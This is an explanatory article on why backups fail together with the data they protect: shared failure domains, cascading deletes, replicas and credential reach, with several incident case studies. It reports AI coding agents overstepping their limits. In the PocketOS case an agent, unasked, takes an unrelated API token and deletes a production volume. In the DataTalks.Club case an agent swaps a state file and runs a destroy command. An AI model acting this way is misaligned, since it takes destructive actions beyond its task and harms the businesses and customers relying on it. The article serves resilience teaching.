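# When an automated actor destroys data and the backups fail with it

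## Backups, snapshots and what it means to share a failure domain

A backup is a second copy of data that an organisation keeps in case it loses the original. Companies and governments keep backups because disks wear out, buildings burn, and people and programs delete the wrong thing. A backup works only if whatever destroys the original leaves the recovery path intact. The recovery path consists of the copy and the passwords, encryption keys, software and staff needed to restore it.

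A backup is no help if the event that destroys the data also removes the means of recovering it. A fire can burn a server and the backup disk in the next rack. A program with valid permissions can delete a database and its backups in the same run.

### What each kind of copy records

People use the word "backup" loosely for several different things, and the differences decide which accidents each one survives.

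A *snapshot* records the state of a disk or database at one moment. Making one is nearly instant because most storage systems copy nothing at first. They preserve the old version of a block of data only when it changes, and the snapshot and the live disk share all the unchanged blocks. This method, called copy-on-write, usually leaves the snapshot on the same storage as the original data. Railway, a company that hosts applications and databases, sells such snapshots as backups. Railway's *Backups* lists as a caveat that wiping a volume (a virtual disk) deletes all of its backups. The software company PocketOS lost its volume's backups this way in 2026, when an AI agent deleted the volume.

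A *replica* is a second live copy that receives every change to the first, often within seconds. It can take over if the first server fails, but if someone deletes a table on the first server, the replica deletes it too. South Korea's National AI Strategy Committee (국가인공지능전략위원회) distinguishes replicas from backups in the glossary of *AI정부 인프라 거버넌스･혁신 추진방향* (2026), where an agency that has a standby system at another site must still make backups.

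*Point-in-time recovery* lets an operator restore a database to a chosen moment between snapshots. The database writes each change to a log, and an archiving program copies the log to separate storage that already holds a full copy of the database. The operator loads the last full copy from before the chosen moment and replays the log up to that moment. Railway's *Back Up and Restore Postgres* describes a typical setup for Postgres, a widely used database, with weekly full copies, daily incremental ones and a recovery window of roughly four weeks. The restore goes into a new database beside the damaged one, so the operator can compare the two. Recovery can reach back only to the first full copy made after someone switches the feature on, so switching it on after an accident won't bring back the lost data.

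A *backup* in the narrow sense is a complete copy that works without the original system, such as the file that the Postgres tool `pg_dump` writes. The owner can load it at another provider or on a laptop. A *rollback* only returns a program to its previous release or discards a group of database changes that are not yet final. Rolling back a faulty release does not restore the customer records that the release deleted.

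| Form of copy | Where it usually sits | Damage it can undo | Damage it can't undo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Snapshot | The same storage system or account as the live data | A bad edit or a failed upgrade | Loss of the storage, or deletion of the volume |
| Replica | Another server, often in another building | Hardware failure, loss of a site | A harmful change, which it copies |
| Point-in-time recovery | A storage bucket, often in the same cloud account | A harmful change at a known moment | Loss of the account or of the archive |
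| Backup (narrow sense) | Wherever the owner puts it | Any of the above, if the event can't reach it | Loss of whatever changed since the last copy |
| Rollback | The deployment tool or the database itself | A bad release, an unfinished change | Deletions that have already taken effect |

### Recovery point and recovery time

Suppose a company backs up its database every night at 02:00, and at 23:00 one evening a faulty script wipes it. The newest copy is 21 hours old, so the company loses 21 hours of orders, messages or whatever else the database held. This loss is called the recovery point. Staff then need an hour to work out what happened and six hours to load the copy, so the service is back at 06:00, for a recovery time of seven hours. Hourly backups would cut the recovery point to an hour at most but wouldn't change the recovery time.

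Suppose the script also wiped the 02:00 copy, and the newest copy it couldn't reach is a month-end disk from three weeks ago. The recovery point is then three weeks old instead of 21 hours. A shared failure can leave some data recoverable, but only from a copy much older than anyone had planned on.

After the Daejeon fire, 국가인공지능전략위원회 proposed recovery targets for each class of government system. National core systems such as the resident register should be running again within an hour, with no data loss, using two sites that operate simultaneously. Document and budget systems may take up to five days to recover and lose a few minutes of data. These targets are sensible for a fire, but two synchronized sites don't protect against a harmful deletion, because it reaches the second site as quickly as any other change. That is presumably why the glossary still specifies separate backups.

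### The Daejeon fire

A *failure domain* is the set of things that a single event can destroy or disable together. Things in the same failure domain are subject to *correlated failure*, meaning they fail together much more often than they would if they were independent. If two independent copies each have a one in a hundred chance of being destroyed in a given year, the chance of losing both that year is one in ten thousand. If both are in the same room, the chance is at least that of a fire that guts the room, however reliable the disks are.

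A fire broke out on 26 September 2025 at the Daejeon centre of South Korea's National Information Resources Service, which runs computers for government ministries. Workers were moving lithium-ion batteries from a fifth-floor server room to the basement. The Service wanted the batteries away from the servers because a 2022 data centre fire in Pangyo had alerted it to the danger, according to Financial News' *BAI* (2026). The fire therefore started during work meant to take the batteries out of the servers' failure domain. The state auditor, the Board of Audit and Inspection, found that the workers had cut the power to only one of eight battery racks (김, 2026, *감사원 “국정자원 화재는 총체적 인재… 무등록 업체 불법 시공”*).

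The fire burned out one machine room, 7-1. Overnight the centre shut down all 709 systems in the building, and it took 95 days to return them all to normal, according to The Korea Times' *Subcontracting to unlicensed firms blamed for last year's data center fire* (2026). The failure domain for the service was therefore the whole building, while for the data it was mostly the room, where the fire directly damaged 96 systems.

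The worst loss was the G-Drive, an online drive where civil servants kept their working files. An Interior Ministry official called it "completely lost", according to The Asia Business Daily's *"We Will Accelerate Recovery"... 858TB of Government Officials' Work Data Lost*. It held about 858 terabytes and had 125,000 actual users. Another count puts the number of affected civil servants at 191,000, which may include people who had an account but rarely used it. The Ministry of Personnel Management reportedly kept all its work there. Some documents survived because officials file approvals and reports in a separate system called Onnara. The ministry believed that final reports were safe for that reason, but this would not cover the drafts, notes and data behind them.

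The G-Drive had no copy outside the room, which seems to reflect a decision about priorities more than a physical limit. BEST Magazine's *south korea data centre fire halts 647 government services* quotes a ministry source as saying, "The G-Drive couldn't have a backup system due to its large capacity." But at the $0.015 per gigabyte per month that Railway charges for bucket storage, 858 terabytes would cost about $13,000 a month. That figure only gives a sense of scale, because the Korean government could hardly have put officials' files in a foreign company's bucket, and slow storage takes a long time to copy. The auditor's account, as 김 reports it, also fits a decision about priorities. The centre left the G-Drive and the fire agency's "big data" store out of its backups on the grounds that the data was large and unstructured, and both are permanently lost.

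The same ministry source said that the other 95 destroyed systems had backups of some kind. That looks too optimistic, because the audit found that 237 of the 709 systems kept the original and the backup in the same machine room. According to the report of the audit, the fire destroyed both copies for all 237, which is hard to reconcile with a count of 96 systems in the room that burned. The safer conclusion is that a third of the systems could each have lost both data and backup to a fire in a single room.

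Remote backups did not guarantee a quick recovery either. The Asia Business Daily's *NIRS Daejeon Headquarters* (2025) reports that 352 systems had remote backup, but none of the 96 destroyed systems had a standby server elsewhere. The centre said it copied over 60% of major system data online every day and offline at the end of each month. If a system lost its daily copy on 26 September, its month-end copy would have been almost four weeks old. An official of the centre told the strategy committee that restoring backup data by hand and bringing in new equipment took a long time. Recovery therefore depends on replacement machines as well as backups. Of the 58 systems with the highest priority, 12 took more than three weeks to restore, and Financial News partly blames a response manual with no target times for each level of system.

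What happened at Daejeon has also happened elsewhere. A note in the Carnegie Endowment's *Data Retrievability and Back Up Arrangements* (2022) reports that when a data centre of the French hosting company OVH burned, many customers wrote on Twitter that they had kept their backups on another server in the same data centre. These tweets show that it is easy to confuse paying for a second server with having a second location, though they can't establish how common the mistake was.

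### Accounts, credentials, software and people

A failure domain can be physical, such as a disk or a building, but it can also be a cloud account. If the owner closes the account, or the provider closes it by mistake, the data inside may be lost even if the provider kept copies in several cities. Everything that one credential, such as a password or an access key, can delete also shares a failure domain. So do all the copies that one program writes, since a bug that garbles tonight's backup will probably garble tomorrow's.

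A failure domain can also include people and their decisions. A government agency with systems in the Daejeon centre told 국가인공지능전략위원회 that in March 2024 it had asked for disaster recovery for a top-grade system. The centre replied in April that this was impossible until it had settled its policy for that grade, so one pending decision held up the protection the agency had requested.

A backup that is separate from the database in one of these respects may not be separate in the others. Railway recommends a scheduled job that dumps the database into a storage bucket, to get an "offsite copy that survives anything happening to the project". Its instructions start by creating the bucket in that same project, so the dump is off the database's disk but still under the same project and account. Railway mentions a store outside its own service as an alternative, which fits the description much better.

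The best-known rule for keeping copies apart is 3-2-1, which calls for three copies on two kinds of media, with one copy off-site. Most accounts credit it to the photographer Peter Krogh, who described it in a 2000s handbook on managing digital pictures. That origin partly explains which failures the rule covers. A photographer has to worry about a dead drive, a bad batch of discs and a fire in the studio, and the rule protects against all three. Following it would have saved the data on the G-Drive, which had only one copy. The 237 systems with both copies in one room lacked the off-site copy that the rule requires.

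The 3-2-1 rule does not cover accounts, credentials, software or people. A company can satisfy it with a live database, a replica in a second data centre and a dump in a bucket on another continent, using two kinds of storage, even if a single administrator's key can delete all three copies.

The gap matters most when the damage comes from an *automated actor*, meaning software that changes systems without a person approving each step. Examples include a script that deletes old files every night, a deployment pipeline that installs new versions of a program and often alters its database, and a cloud provider's own automation, such as a tool that removes accounts it has marked as expired. The newest kind is the *AI agent*, a language model that runs in a loop and acts through tools such as a command line or a cloud provider's interface. An agent is much less predictable than a script because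 it chooses each command based on the results of the last one, while a script runs the commands someone wrote into it. But all of these actors access data through permissions.

Physical separation can protect backups from a fire, but not from a program that holds a valid key. An automated actor's failure domain is everything it can change with its own credentials or any others it finds. For example, Railway's recommended backup script holds both the login for the live database and the keys for the backup bucket, and Railway suggests adding a step that deletes old dumps. A mistake in that script could destroy the database and the off-site copies together.

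## Copies that are deleted or overwritten with the original

A program can destroy a backup without running a command that names it. When the program deletes a disk or database, the provider may also delete a backup that it has recorded as part of that disk or database. If the program damages the live data instead, a replica copies the damage along with every other change.

### How one request deletes the backups too

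A cloud provider keeps records of each customer's disks, database servers, networks and backups. A backup's record usually identifies the disk or database it came from. Many providers delete the backup when that disk or database is deleted, an arrangement called lifecycle coupling. Their software does this with a *cascading delete*, which removes a record and every other record that depends on it.

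A deletion then goes through four steps:

1. A program sends the provider a request to delete one resource, which it identifies by name or number.
2. The provider checks that the program's key is genuine and allows the deletion. The check doesn't cover the backups separately, because the request doesn't mention them.
3. The provider's software deletes the record of the resource and, by cascade, the records of its backups. The customer can no longer see or restore them.
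4. The storage system frees the space, and new data eventually overwrites the old.

Hours or days may pass between the third step and the fourth. During that time, the provider's engineers can sometimes recover a copy that the customer can no longer see.

Providers have decent reasons to delete backups along with the disk. Someone who deletes a disk usually wants to stop paying for it, and backups that outlive it continue to cost money, according to AWS's *Deleting a DB instance*. With copy-on-write snapshots, keeping the snapshot can also mean keeping most of the disk. But if someone deletes the wrong disk, the backups are lost too. Well before the PocketOS incident, a Railway customer, tlonny, raised this risk in *Is there a way to protect PG backups (from volume wipe)*. The customer often wiped test volumes and feared wiping the production one by accident, "only to discover backups are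 gone too". Another user replied that there seemed to be no way to prevent it.

According to Huawei Cloud's *Will the Backup Data File Be Retained*, deleting a database also automatically deletes its backup files, so customers who want to keep the data should make a manual backup first. Google Cloud's NetApp Volumes storage service instead keeps backups in a separate vault, according to *About backups*, and a customer who has lost or deleted a volume can restore a backup to a new one.

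### PocketOS, 24 April 2026

PocketOS makes software that car rental firms use for reservations, payments and customer records. Its founder, Crane, gave the fullest account of its data loss in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, a post on X the day after the loss.

On a Friday afternoon, the AI coding agent Cursor, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in PocketOS's staging environment, a copy of the system for trying out changes. It found a credential mismatch, meaning that a password or key wasn't the one the system expected. Although nobody had asked it to delete anything, it tried to fix the problem by deleting a Railway volume.

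To do so, the agent needed an API token, a string of characters that identifies a program to Railway as acting for a customer. It found one in a file unrelated to the task. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains, and didn't know that it could also delete volumes. The agent then sent Railway a single `volumeDelete` request with the ID of the volume that held the production database. Railway's interface required no confirmation and ran the deletion immediately. This took nine seconds, by Crane's count.

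When Crane asked the agent why it had done this, it wrote that it had guessed the deletion "would be scoped to staging only" and hadn't checked whether the staging and production environments shared the volume. This "confession" made the post famous, but it's weak evidence about the cause, because a language model asked to explain an earlier action writes a plausible explanation that may not match what produced the action. There is stronger evidence for the request itself. *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab's account for Railway, confirms both the call and the token that the agent found on the user's machine.

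The newest backup that PocketOS could load was three months old. On Saturday morning people arrived at rental counters to collect cars, and the rental firms had no record of them. Crane spent the day helping the firms rebuild their bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. Stripe, the payment company, was still billing firms that had signed up within those three months, but they had no account in the restored database. Restoring an old copy of one system leaves its records inconsistent with those of the systems that kept running, and Crane expected fixing these mismatches to take weeks.

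### Two accounts of what happened to the backups

Crane wrote that the backups were deleted with the volume because Railway stored them in it, and he cited the caveat in Railway's documentation. He added that more than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still couldn't tell him whether recovery was possible. On Sunday he reported that Railway's chief executive "got our data restored within 30 minutes" of finding out (Leib, 2026, *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company*).

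A few days later, Abdelwahab explained for Railway that the request had set off a cascading delete in the company's own records, which made the backups "look unavailable" in the customer's dashboard. He said Railway also keeps off-site "disaster backups" for every customer, whether or not the customer has configured any backups, in case hardware fails or a data centre is lost. He wrote that PocketOS had all its data back.

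Both accounts can be true. Crane was describing the third step of the deletion, after which he had no backups he could see or use, while Railway was describing what remained in storage. It is less clear which copy Railway used to restore the data. Abdelwahab implies that it was the off-site disaster backup, but the chief executive mentioned user backups and disaster backups together in his statement to Leib. If Railway used the disaster copy, the cascade may have destroyed PocketOS's own backups, but if it used those backups, the cascade had removed only their records. Either way, PocketOS could not have recovered its recent data without Railway's help.

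Another customer had asked for the same help eleven days earlier, on 13 April. In *Postgress volume lost*, antjanlaban (2026) reported finding two volumes attached at the same place, which stopped the database from starting. The customer deleted the wrong one with the same `volumeDelete` request. A Railway employee replied that the request "performs an immediate, permanent deletion without a grace period", and that the 48-hour recovery window applied only to deletions through the dashboard. The employee didn't mention disaster backups, perhaps because no usable copy of that volume existed or because they didn't think to look. Crane's post had drawn more than 6.8 million views by the time Leib wrote about it, so PocketOS's experience is a poor guide to what an ordinary support request would get.

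Railway has since extended the 48-hour delay to deletions through the API, including the deletion of the backups themselves. The backups are still tied to the volume, however, which creates a less obvious trap after a restore. When a customer restores a backup, Railway attaches a new volume and leaves the old one in the project, detached. Backups newer than the one restored stay with the old volume. A customer who tidies up by deleting that volume would therefore delete the newest backups too. (Railway's guide for Postgres gives a different version, in which the restore itself removes the newer backups.)

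### DataTalks.Club, 26 February 2026

At PocketOS, the agent named one volume. In the next case, the agent replaced a list, and a program then deleted everything on the new list.

Alexey Grigorev runs DataTalks.Club, an online community that teaches data engineering. Its course platform held two and a half years of homework, projects and leaderboard entries in a database on Amazon's cloud, AWS. He explains how he lost that database in *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More*, which he wrote under the name alexeyondata.

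Grigorev managed the platform with Terraform, a tool that creates and deletes cloud resources to match a written description. Terraform keeps a *state file*, which lists the resources it manages. If the file is missing, Terraform has no record of these resources and plans to create them all again. The command `terraform destroy` deletes everything on the list.

On that Thursday evening Grigorev was moving a different website to AWS with the help of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The agent had advised keeping the new site separate from the course platform. He put both in one Terraform setup anyway, to save perhaps $5 to $10 a month. The night then went as follows:

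1. At about 22:00 the agent ran Terraform on Grigorev's new computer. The state file was still on the old one, so Terraform began creating duplicates of resources that already existed.
2. Grigorev noticed the long list of new resources and stopped the run, but Terraform had already created some of them. He told the agent to find the duplicates and delete only those.
3. While the agent was working, he copied the old Terraform folder across, state file included, so that the agent could compare the two sets of resources.
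4. The agent unpacked the folder and replaced the current state file with the old one, which listed the whole course platform. Grigorev didn't notice.
5. The agent had trouble deleting the duplicates one at a time and announced that it would use `terraform destroy`, which would be "cleaner and simpler". Grigorev thought this logical and let it go ahead.
6. At about 23:00 Terraform deleted the production database, the private network, the servers and the load balancers.

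Grigorev could have objected at step five, but the proposal looked reasonable. With the newer state file in place, the same command would have removed little more than the duplicates. What the command would delete depended on a file that had changed a few minutes earlier, so someone who read only the command could not see the danger. Terraform can print what it is about to delete and wait for a "yes", but alexeyondata's timeline describes an auto-approve command, which skips that question.

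AWS made a snapshot of the database every night at 02:00, but when Grigorev looked for the latest one, the console showed no snapshots. The event log listed a backup from that morning, but the entry would not open. Around midnight he upgraded his support plan, which added about 10% to his bill, and filed a new ticket. About 40 minutes later, AWS confirmed that the deletion request had removed the database and all its snapshots. However, AWS's staff had found a snapshot on their side that he could not see, and they escalated the case internally. The snapshot reappeared in his console 24 hours after the deletion. The restored database had 1,943,200 rows in its table of course answers alone.

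If AWS restored nothing later than the 02:00 snapshot, which was 21 hours old at the time of the deletion, a day's submissions would have been missing. Grigorev doesn't report any such loss. He writes that the older courses' data would have been lost permanently if AWS had found nothing.

### Which backups AWS deletes with a database

AWS documents what happens to each kind of copy when someone deletes a managed database (a "DB instance"). The outcome depends mostly on who made the copy and on two options in the deletion request.

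| Copy | What AWS does when someone deletes the database | What changes the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Automated backups in the same region | Deletes them at once | The request can ask to retain them for their normal retention period |
| Automated backups replicated to another region | Keeps them | Nothing in the deletion request |
| Manual snapshots | Keeps them | Nothing in the deletion request |
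| Final snapshot | Takes one before deleting, and keeps it | The request can skip it |
| Read replicas in the same region | Turns each into an independent database | Nothing in the deletion request |

AWS's *DeleteDBInstance* says that a request that leaves both options at their defaults deletes the automated backups but creates a final snapshot, so the customer still has the data. The caller must name the snapshot, so skipping it is less work, and the sample request on the same page does skip it. Grigorev found no final snapshot, so his Terraform setup had presumably skipped it too.

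Like AWS, Terraform deletes a database's automated backups along with the database by default. Engineers at GitLab, a company that hosts software projects, note this in *Turn off delete_automated_backups on RDS instances*. They wanted the setting off for one of their products in case Terraform ever deleted a database inadvertently. A retained backup has what a restore needs, including the snapshots, transaction logs and database settings, according to AWS's *Retaining automated backups*. The option to retain backups doesn't exist for Multi-AZ clusters, which spread one database over several data centres.

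AWS also has more safeguards against deletion for people using its web console than for programs calling its API. Someone deleting a database in the console must type "delete me" first, while a program can delete it without that step. Deletion protection, a setting that blocks deletion until someone switches it off, is on by default for databases created in the console. It isn't on by default for other databases, so one that a script or Terraform creates probably starts without it. Similarly, until April 2026, Railway delayed deletions made in its dashboard but not those made through its API.

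AWS warns that automated backups can't be recovered once deleted, but it also advises anyone who deletes a database by accident to contact support immediately, because recovery "might be possible for up to six days". Grigorev's snapshot shows that this sometimes works. Customers can't rely on it, though, because AWS doesn't guarantee recovery and only its staff can see the copy.

After the incident, Grigorev switched on deletion protection in both Terraform and AWS and began making backups that Terraform does not manage. The second measure protects backups from `terraform destroy`, which deletes any snapshots that Terraform manages, even though AWS keeps manual snapshots when it deletes a database.

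### Replicas that repeat the damage

AWS turns a read replica into an independent database when someone deletes the original, so the replica can survive that deletion, but not a harmful command run inside the original.

A Postgres replica reads the write-ahead log, the same log that point-in-time recovery uses, and makes the same changes in the same order. It therefore repeats mistaken deletions as well as intended ones. By default, a replica applies each change as soon as it can, according to the PostgreSQL manual. `DROP TABLE`, which deletes a table and its contents, reaches every replica "nearly instantly", according to GitLab's *How we used delayed replication for disaster recovery with PostgreSQL* (2019). The same happens when a faulty script overwrites every price with zero. Adding more replicas gives no protection against such errors, since each receives the same log.

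A *delayed replica* gets the same log but shows each change a fixed time after the main database completes it. GitLab set the delay to eight hours, so at noon its replica showed the data as it stood at four in the morning. Postgres delays only the *commit*, the log entry that makes a group of changes final. The replica writes the changes themselves to disk without waiting, but nobody can see them until the commit takes effect.

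GitLab needed the replica in October 2018, after a user deleted a label from one of its largest projects. The deletion also removed the links between that label and all the issues and proposed code changes that carried it. The engineers recovered them in four stages:

1. They paused the replica, so that it could not go on to apply the deletion.
2. They removed the delay and gave the replica a target time, 09:25 UTC on 12 October, just before the deletion.
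3. The replica applied the waiting log at full speed and stopped at the target.
4. The engineers exported the label and its links, and imported them into the live database.

If the target time is too early, the replica lacks good changes from the last few minutes. If it is too late, the replica applies the deletion, and the engineers have to start again from an ordinary backup. GitLab suggests logging the transaction numbers of dangerous commands, because a transaction number marks exactly where to stop.

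Applying the log took 50 minutes, and the whole repair took 90. With an ordinary backup, GitLab would first have had to fetch a full copy of about two terabytes, which took roughly five hours, and then apply up to 24 hours of log. The replica applied at most eight hours of log in its 50 minutes, so 24 hours of log would have taken at least two and a half hours at the same pace. In the worst case, the delayed replica shortened the recovery from more than seven hours to an hour and a half. The replica also tests the archive continuously, since a damaged log file would stop it and someone would notice. GitLab has kept the method, and *Deleted Project Restoration*, its instructions for engineers, has a special procedure for projects deleted less than eight hours ago.

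A delayed replica helps only if someone notices the damage before the delay runs out. If a script empties a table at 18:00, a replica with an eight-hour delay will repeat the deletion at 02:00, before staff arrive at 09:00. AWS's *Configuring delayed replication with RDS for PostgreSQL* gives 24 hours as the maximum delay, which covers a night but not a weekend. GitLab recommends keeping ordinary backups as well, to protect against the loss of a data centre and corruption that nobody notices at first.

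When someone promotes a delayed replica to a main database, AWS ignores the delay and applies all the waiting changes immediately. An engineer who promotes the replica in a hurry to save the clean copy would destroy it. AWS also promotes replicas automatically when someone deletes the original database. These rules suggest that if a program drops the tables and then deletes the database, the deletion would make AWS drop the tables from the delayed replica too.

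AWS terminates delayed replicas during a major version upgrade, and the customer has to recreate them by hand. After a restart, a delayed replica stops receiving the log until the delay has passed. Meanwhile, the log builds up on the main database and can fill its disk, which could stop the database if the replica is badly monitored.

### Dropped tables on a healthy disk

Deleting a volume and dropping the tables on it cause the same data loss for a customer, but they are different events for the provider. To delete a volume, the provider's own software removes a disk, and the provider may have logged the deletion, delayed it or kept a spare copy. Dropping tables leaves the disk in place, and the database software writes to it as usual, so the storage system detects no failure.

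After the PocketOS incident, a Railway customer reported in *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup* (docrocket-mad) that they had lost an active business's bookings, customer details and financial records 20 minutes earlier. `DROP SCHEMA CASCADE` deletes a group of tables and everything that depends on them, so this was also a cascading delete, but inside the database. The customer had no backups and asked Railway to check the disaster backups that Abdelwahab had described. The reply marked as the solution described the two incidents as "two very different scenarios". Railway has safeguards for volume deletion, but it can't undo a query that a user runs in a database that is working properly.

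This answer isn't entirely satisfying, because an off-site copy from the night before would still have contained the tables. It could not have reversed a single query, but it could have restored everything up to that night. Railway may refresh its disaster copies so often that they behave like replicas, or it may reserve them for its own failures; which is unclear from the reply. docrocket-mad accepted the distinction, complained that Abdelwahab's post had "arguably created the impression that Railway protects against more than it does", and started trying to reconstruct the data from the write-ahead log.

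This was still the case in September 2026. In *Volume data loss*, pernorrgren found that the users and courses tables in a live application were empty, and didn't know why. Railway replied automatically that the volume was attached, healthy and about one gigabyte, so something had happened in the database. Railway could not restore the data without backups or point-in-time recovery enabled beforehand.

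Volume backups did not help PocketOS, but they would have worked well for both of these customers, because dropping a table does not delete the volume or its snapshots. According to Railway's Postgres guide, volume backups protect against "data mistakes", but only separate dumps protect against the deletion of the volume. Point-in-time recovery suits a dropped table even better, since the operator can stop the replay just before the command. Railway made this a single terminal command in *Changelog #0306* (2026), which can restore a database to its state 30 minutes earlier.

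Corrupting writes are harder to repair than dropped tables because the application keeps running and people keep adding good data alongside the bad. Restoring the whole database to the moment before the first bad write would erase every order and message since then. When a faulty release has damaged some rows, Railway advises restoring a second copy of the database from the minute before the release and copying back only those rows, which is also how GitLab recovered its label. This works only if someone can tell which rows the program changed.

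## Credentials, accounts and encryption keys that reach both data and backups

Even without a cascading delete, a program can destroy a database and all its backups if one login has permission to delete them all. It only has to send one delete request for the database and one for each backup.

### What a credential can reach

The *reach* of a credential is the set of resources that its holder can alter or delete, either directly or by using it to get another credential. For example, if a key can't alter or delete the backups directly but can open a file containing a second key that can, the backups are within the first key's reach.

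Working out the reach of a credential takes four steps:

1. Start a list with that credential alone.
2. Add every credential that anything on the list can read, create or reset.
3. Repeat the second step until there is nothing left to add.
4. Collect everything that the credentials on the list can alter or delete.

Let L(c) be the finished list for credential c, and let D(k) be the resources that credential k can alter or delete directly. The reach of c is R(c) = ⋃ D(k) over every k in L(c). A copy protects the data against whoever holds c only if the copy lies outside R(c).

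A small company might have one database and four copies of it. A replica runs in a second region. The cloud provider takes a snapshot every night and keeps it on separate storage. A scheduled job writes a nightly dump to a bucket in a second cloud account, which the company opened just for backups. Once a month someone copies a dump to a disk, unplugs it and puts it in a safe.

The company has three credentials. The deployment pipeline's key can change and drop tables in the database. The administrator's key controls everything in the main cloud account. The backup job's key can read the database, and can write and delete dumps in the bucket. Someone once pasted the administrator's key into the pipeline's settings to create a server, and the key is still there. The backup job's key is kept in the main account's secret store, where the job reads it each night.

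| | Pipeline's key | Administrator's key | Backup job's key |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live database | Directly | Directly | No |
| Replica in a second region | Directly, since it repeats each change | Directly | No |
| Nightly snapshots | Through the administrator's key | Directly | No |
| Dumps in the backup account | Through the other two keys | Through the backup key | Directly |
| Monthly disk in the safe | No | No | No |

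The pipeline's key has direct permission to destroy one copy, the administrator's key two, and the backup key one. With stored keys included, the pipeline's and administrator's keys can each destroy three of the four copies. The company would then have only a disk that may be a month old, even though it pays for a separate backup account.

Removing the administrator's key from the pipeline's settings would leave the pipeline with access to only the database and its replica. Someone reviewing delete permissions could easily miss the problem, because permission to read a settings file doesn't look dangerous.

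### Code Spaces, June 2014

Code Spaces hosted source code for software developers on Amazon's cloud. On 17 June 2014 someone flooded its servers with traffic, left messages in its Amazon control panel and demanded a large fee to stop. *Code Spaces destroyed in wake of extortion demand* (Dissent, 2014) reproduced the company's statement about what followed. In that statement, Code Spaces did not explain how the intruder got into the panel.

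Staff first checked whether the intruder had also got into the servers and found no sign of it. Logging in to a server required private keys, which the intruder didn't have. But anyone using the panel could delete a server without logging in to it. Staff then changed the panel's passwords to lock the intruder out. The intruder, who had already created several spare logins, noticed the attempt and began deleting things at random.

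Before Code Spaces regained control, the intruder deleted all of its disk snapshots, storage buckets and machine images (templates for rebuilding servers), along with some live disks and servers. The company had advertised that it kept copies of its customers' code on three continents, but it reported that even its off-site backups were partly or completely gone.

Code Spaces customers who used Git, a system for tracking versions of code, could still export their repositories, although every backup of them was gone. Those who used Subversion, an older system, kept or lost their live repositories depending on the format of the web address, presumably because the two formats led to different servers. Code Spaces still closed, because it could not bear the cost of repairs and refunds or the damage to its credibility.

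The attack lasted 12 hours and a person did the deleting, so automation had nothing to do with the outcome. The second step of the calculation includes credentials that someone can create because, as with the spare logins here, changing a stolen password does not cancel the logins the thief has already made with it.

### Maersk and NotPetya, June 2017

The Danish shipping company Maersk lost most of its computers to NotPetya, malware that collected credentials as it spread. NotPetya posed as ransomware but encrypted Windows machines beyond practical repair. Idaho National Laboratory's *Precursor Analysis Report* (2022) reconstructs the attack from public accounts. The malware arrived on 22 June in an update to M.E.Doc, a Ukrainian tax program that Maersk's office in Ukraine ran on one server. An administrator logged in to that server on 26 June, and NotPetya stole the administrator's credentials.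 The attack began the next day.

The login belonged to a domain administrator, who could control Windows machines across the whole company. Adam Banks, then Maersk's technology chief, said the administrator had logged in only to inventory the server before its planned move to the cloud. He said in Computer Weekly's *NotPetya offers industry-wide lessons, says Maersk’s tech chief* that the malware infected 55,000 PCs and 7,000 servers in seven minutes, "when it basically ran out of things to infect". The server figure is doubtful, since the same article gives Maersk 6,200 servers in total. Idaho National Laboratory reports that Maersk had to replace 49,000 computers and 3,500 servers.

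The worst loss was Active Directory, Microsoft's system for recording a company's users, machines and passwords. Maersk needed it to rebuild the network, because without it the other Windows systems could not check what each user was allowed to do. Active Directory runs on servers called *domain controllers*. Each controller holds a copy of the directory and passes its changes to the others, so they back one another up well against a dead disk or a fire. But they were all Windows machines that one administrator's login could reach.

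Andrew Powell, who became Maersk's security chief a year after the attack, said that the company had never thought it possible to lose both the primary and the backup directory. "We thought we had nothing to restart the network with," he said, according to Dark Reading's *Maersk CISO Says NotPeyta Devastated Several Unnamed US firms*. Then staff found that one controller, in Lagos, had been off during the attack because of a power cut. The local administrator took out the hard drive, and Maersk's corporate jet carried him and the drive to Copenhagen. Recovering Active Directory still took nine days. (Many retellings place this office in Ghana, but both executives say Lagos.)

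The two executives disagree about how much depended on the power cut. In Riviera's *Maersk’s chief information security officer shares how the company changed*, Powell calls the Lagos copy the only reason Maersk could recover. Banks, who ran the recovery, said in 2025 that the copy saved up to four weeks. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *#Infosec2025*, the malware did not infect the mainframes, the Linux machines or the storage network, so Maersk could still restore from its backups. However, the index of what each backup held was on an infected server. Banks's version is easier to believe, since he was there and the backups of business data survived.

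Powell also said that NotPetya's makers designed it to destroy online backups. Idaho National Laboratory's list of the file types NotPetya encrypted gives his claim some support, because it includes `.bak` files, database dumps and virtual disks. But the list also includes Word documents, spreadsheets and emails, and a program that encrypts nearly everything within reach will encrypt backups even if its makers didn't target them.

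Banks guessed that NotPetya would have hit 400 to 500 machines instead of 55,000 if nobody at Maersk had held *standing privileges*, meaning administrator rights that people hold all the time. At a payments company where he had worked earlier, employees had to request such rights for each job and lost them after a limited period. He described no calculation behind his figure, but removing standing privileges would surely have reduced the number of machines hit. A.P. Moller - Maersk's *2017 Annual Report* puts the effect of the attack on profits at $250–300 million. Banks has since given higher totals, most recently $700 million.

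### UniSuper, May 2024

UniSuper, an Australian pension fund with about 647,000 members, lost its main systems when its cloud provider automatically deleted them. No attacker or stolen credential was involved.

Google Cloud's *Sharing details on a recent incident impacting one of our customers* (2024) traces the deletion to early 2023, when Google's staff left one field blank in an internal tool. They were using the tool to set up UniSuper's "private cloud", a group of machines that run the customer's own virtual servers. The tool filled in a fixed term of one year, which nobody knew it would do, and Google's system deleted the private cloud when the year ended. Google normally notifies a customer before carrying out a deletion the customer has requested, but UniSuper got no warning because it had not requested this one.

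UniSuper had kept duplicates in "two geographies", according to its joint statement with Google (UniSuper, 2024), and the deletion removed both. Google later described the location as one region with two zones, which are separate sites fairly close together. Google's description is probably the accurate one, since UniSuper's page now refers readers to it for clarification. The distance between the copies made no difference because Google's software treated them as a single subscription with a single end date.

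Reports also differ on which backups made UniSuper's recovery possible. The joint statement credits copies that UniSuper kept with another provider. Google's account credits backups in Google Cloud Storage, in the same region as the deleted systems, together with another company's backup software. iTnews' *APRA presses banks, funds to check backup storage and deletion controls* was corrected on this point after both organisations stressed the role of Google's storage. The Pragmatic Engineer's *Google Cloud deletes Australian trading fund’s infra* (2024) therefore seems wrong to say that UniSuper would have lost everything it stored with Google without an outside backup.

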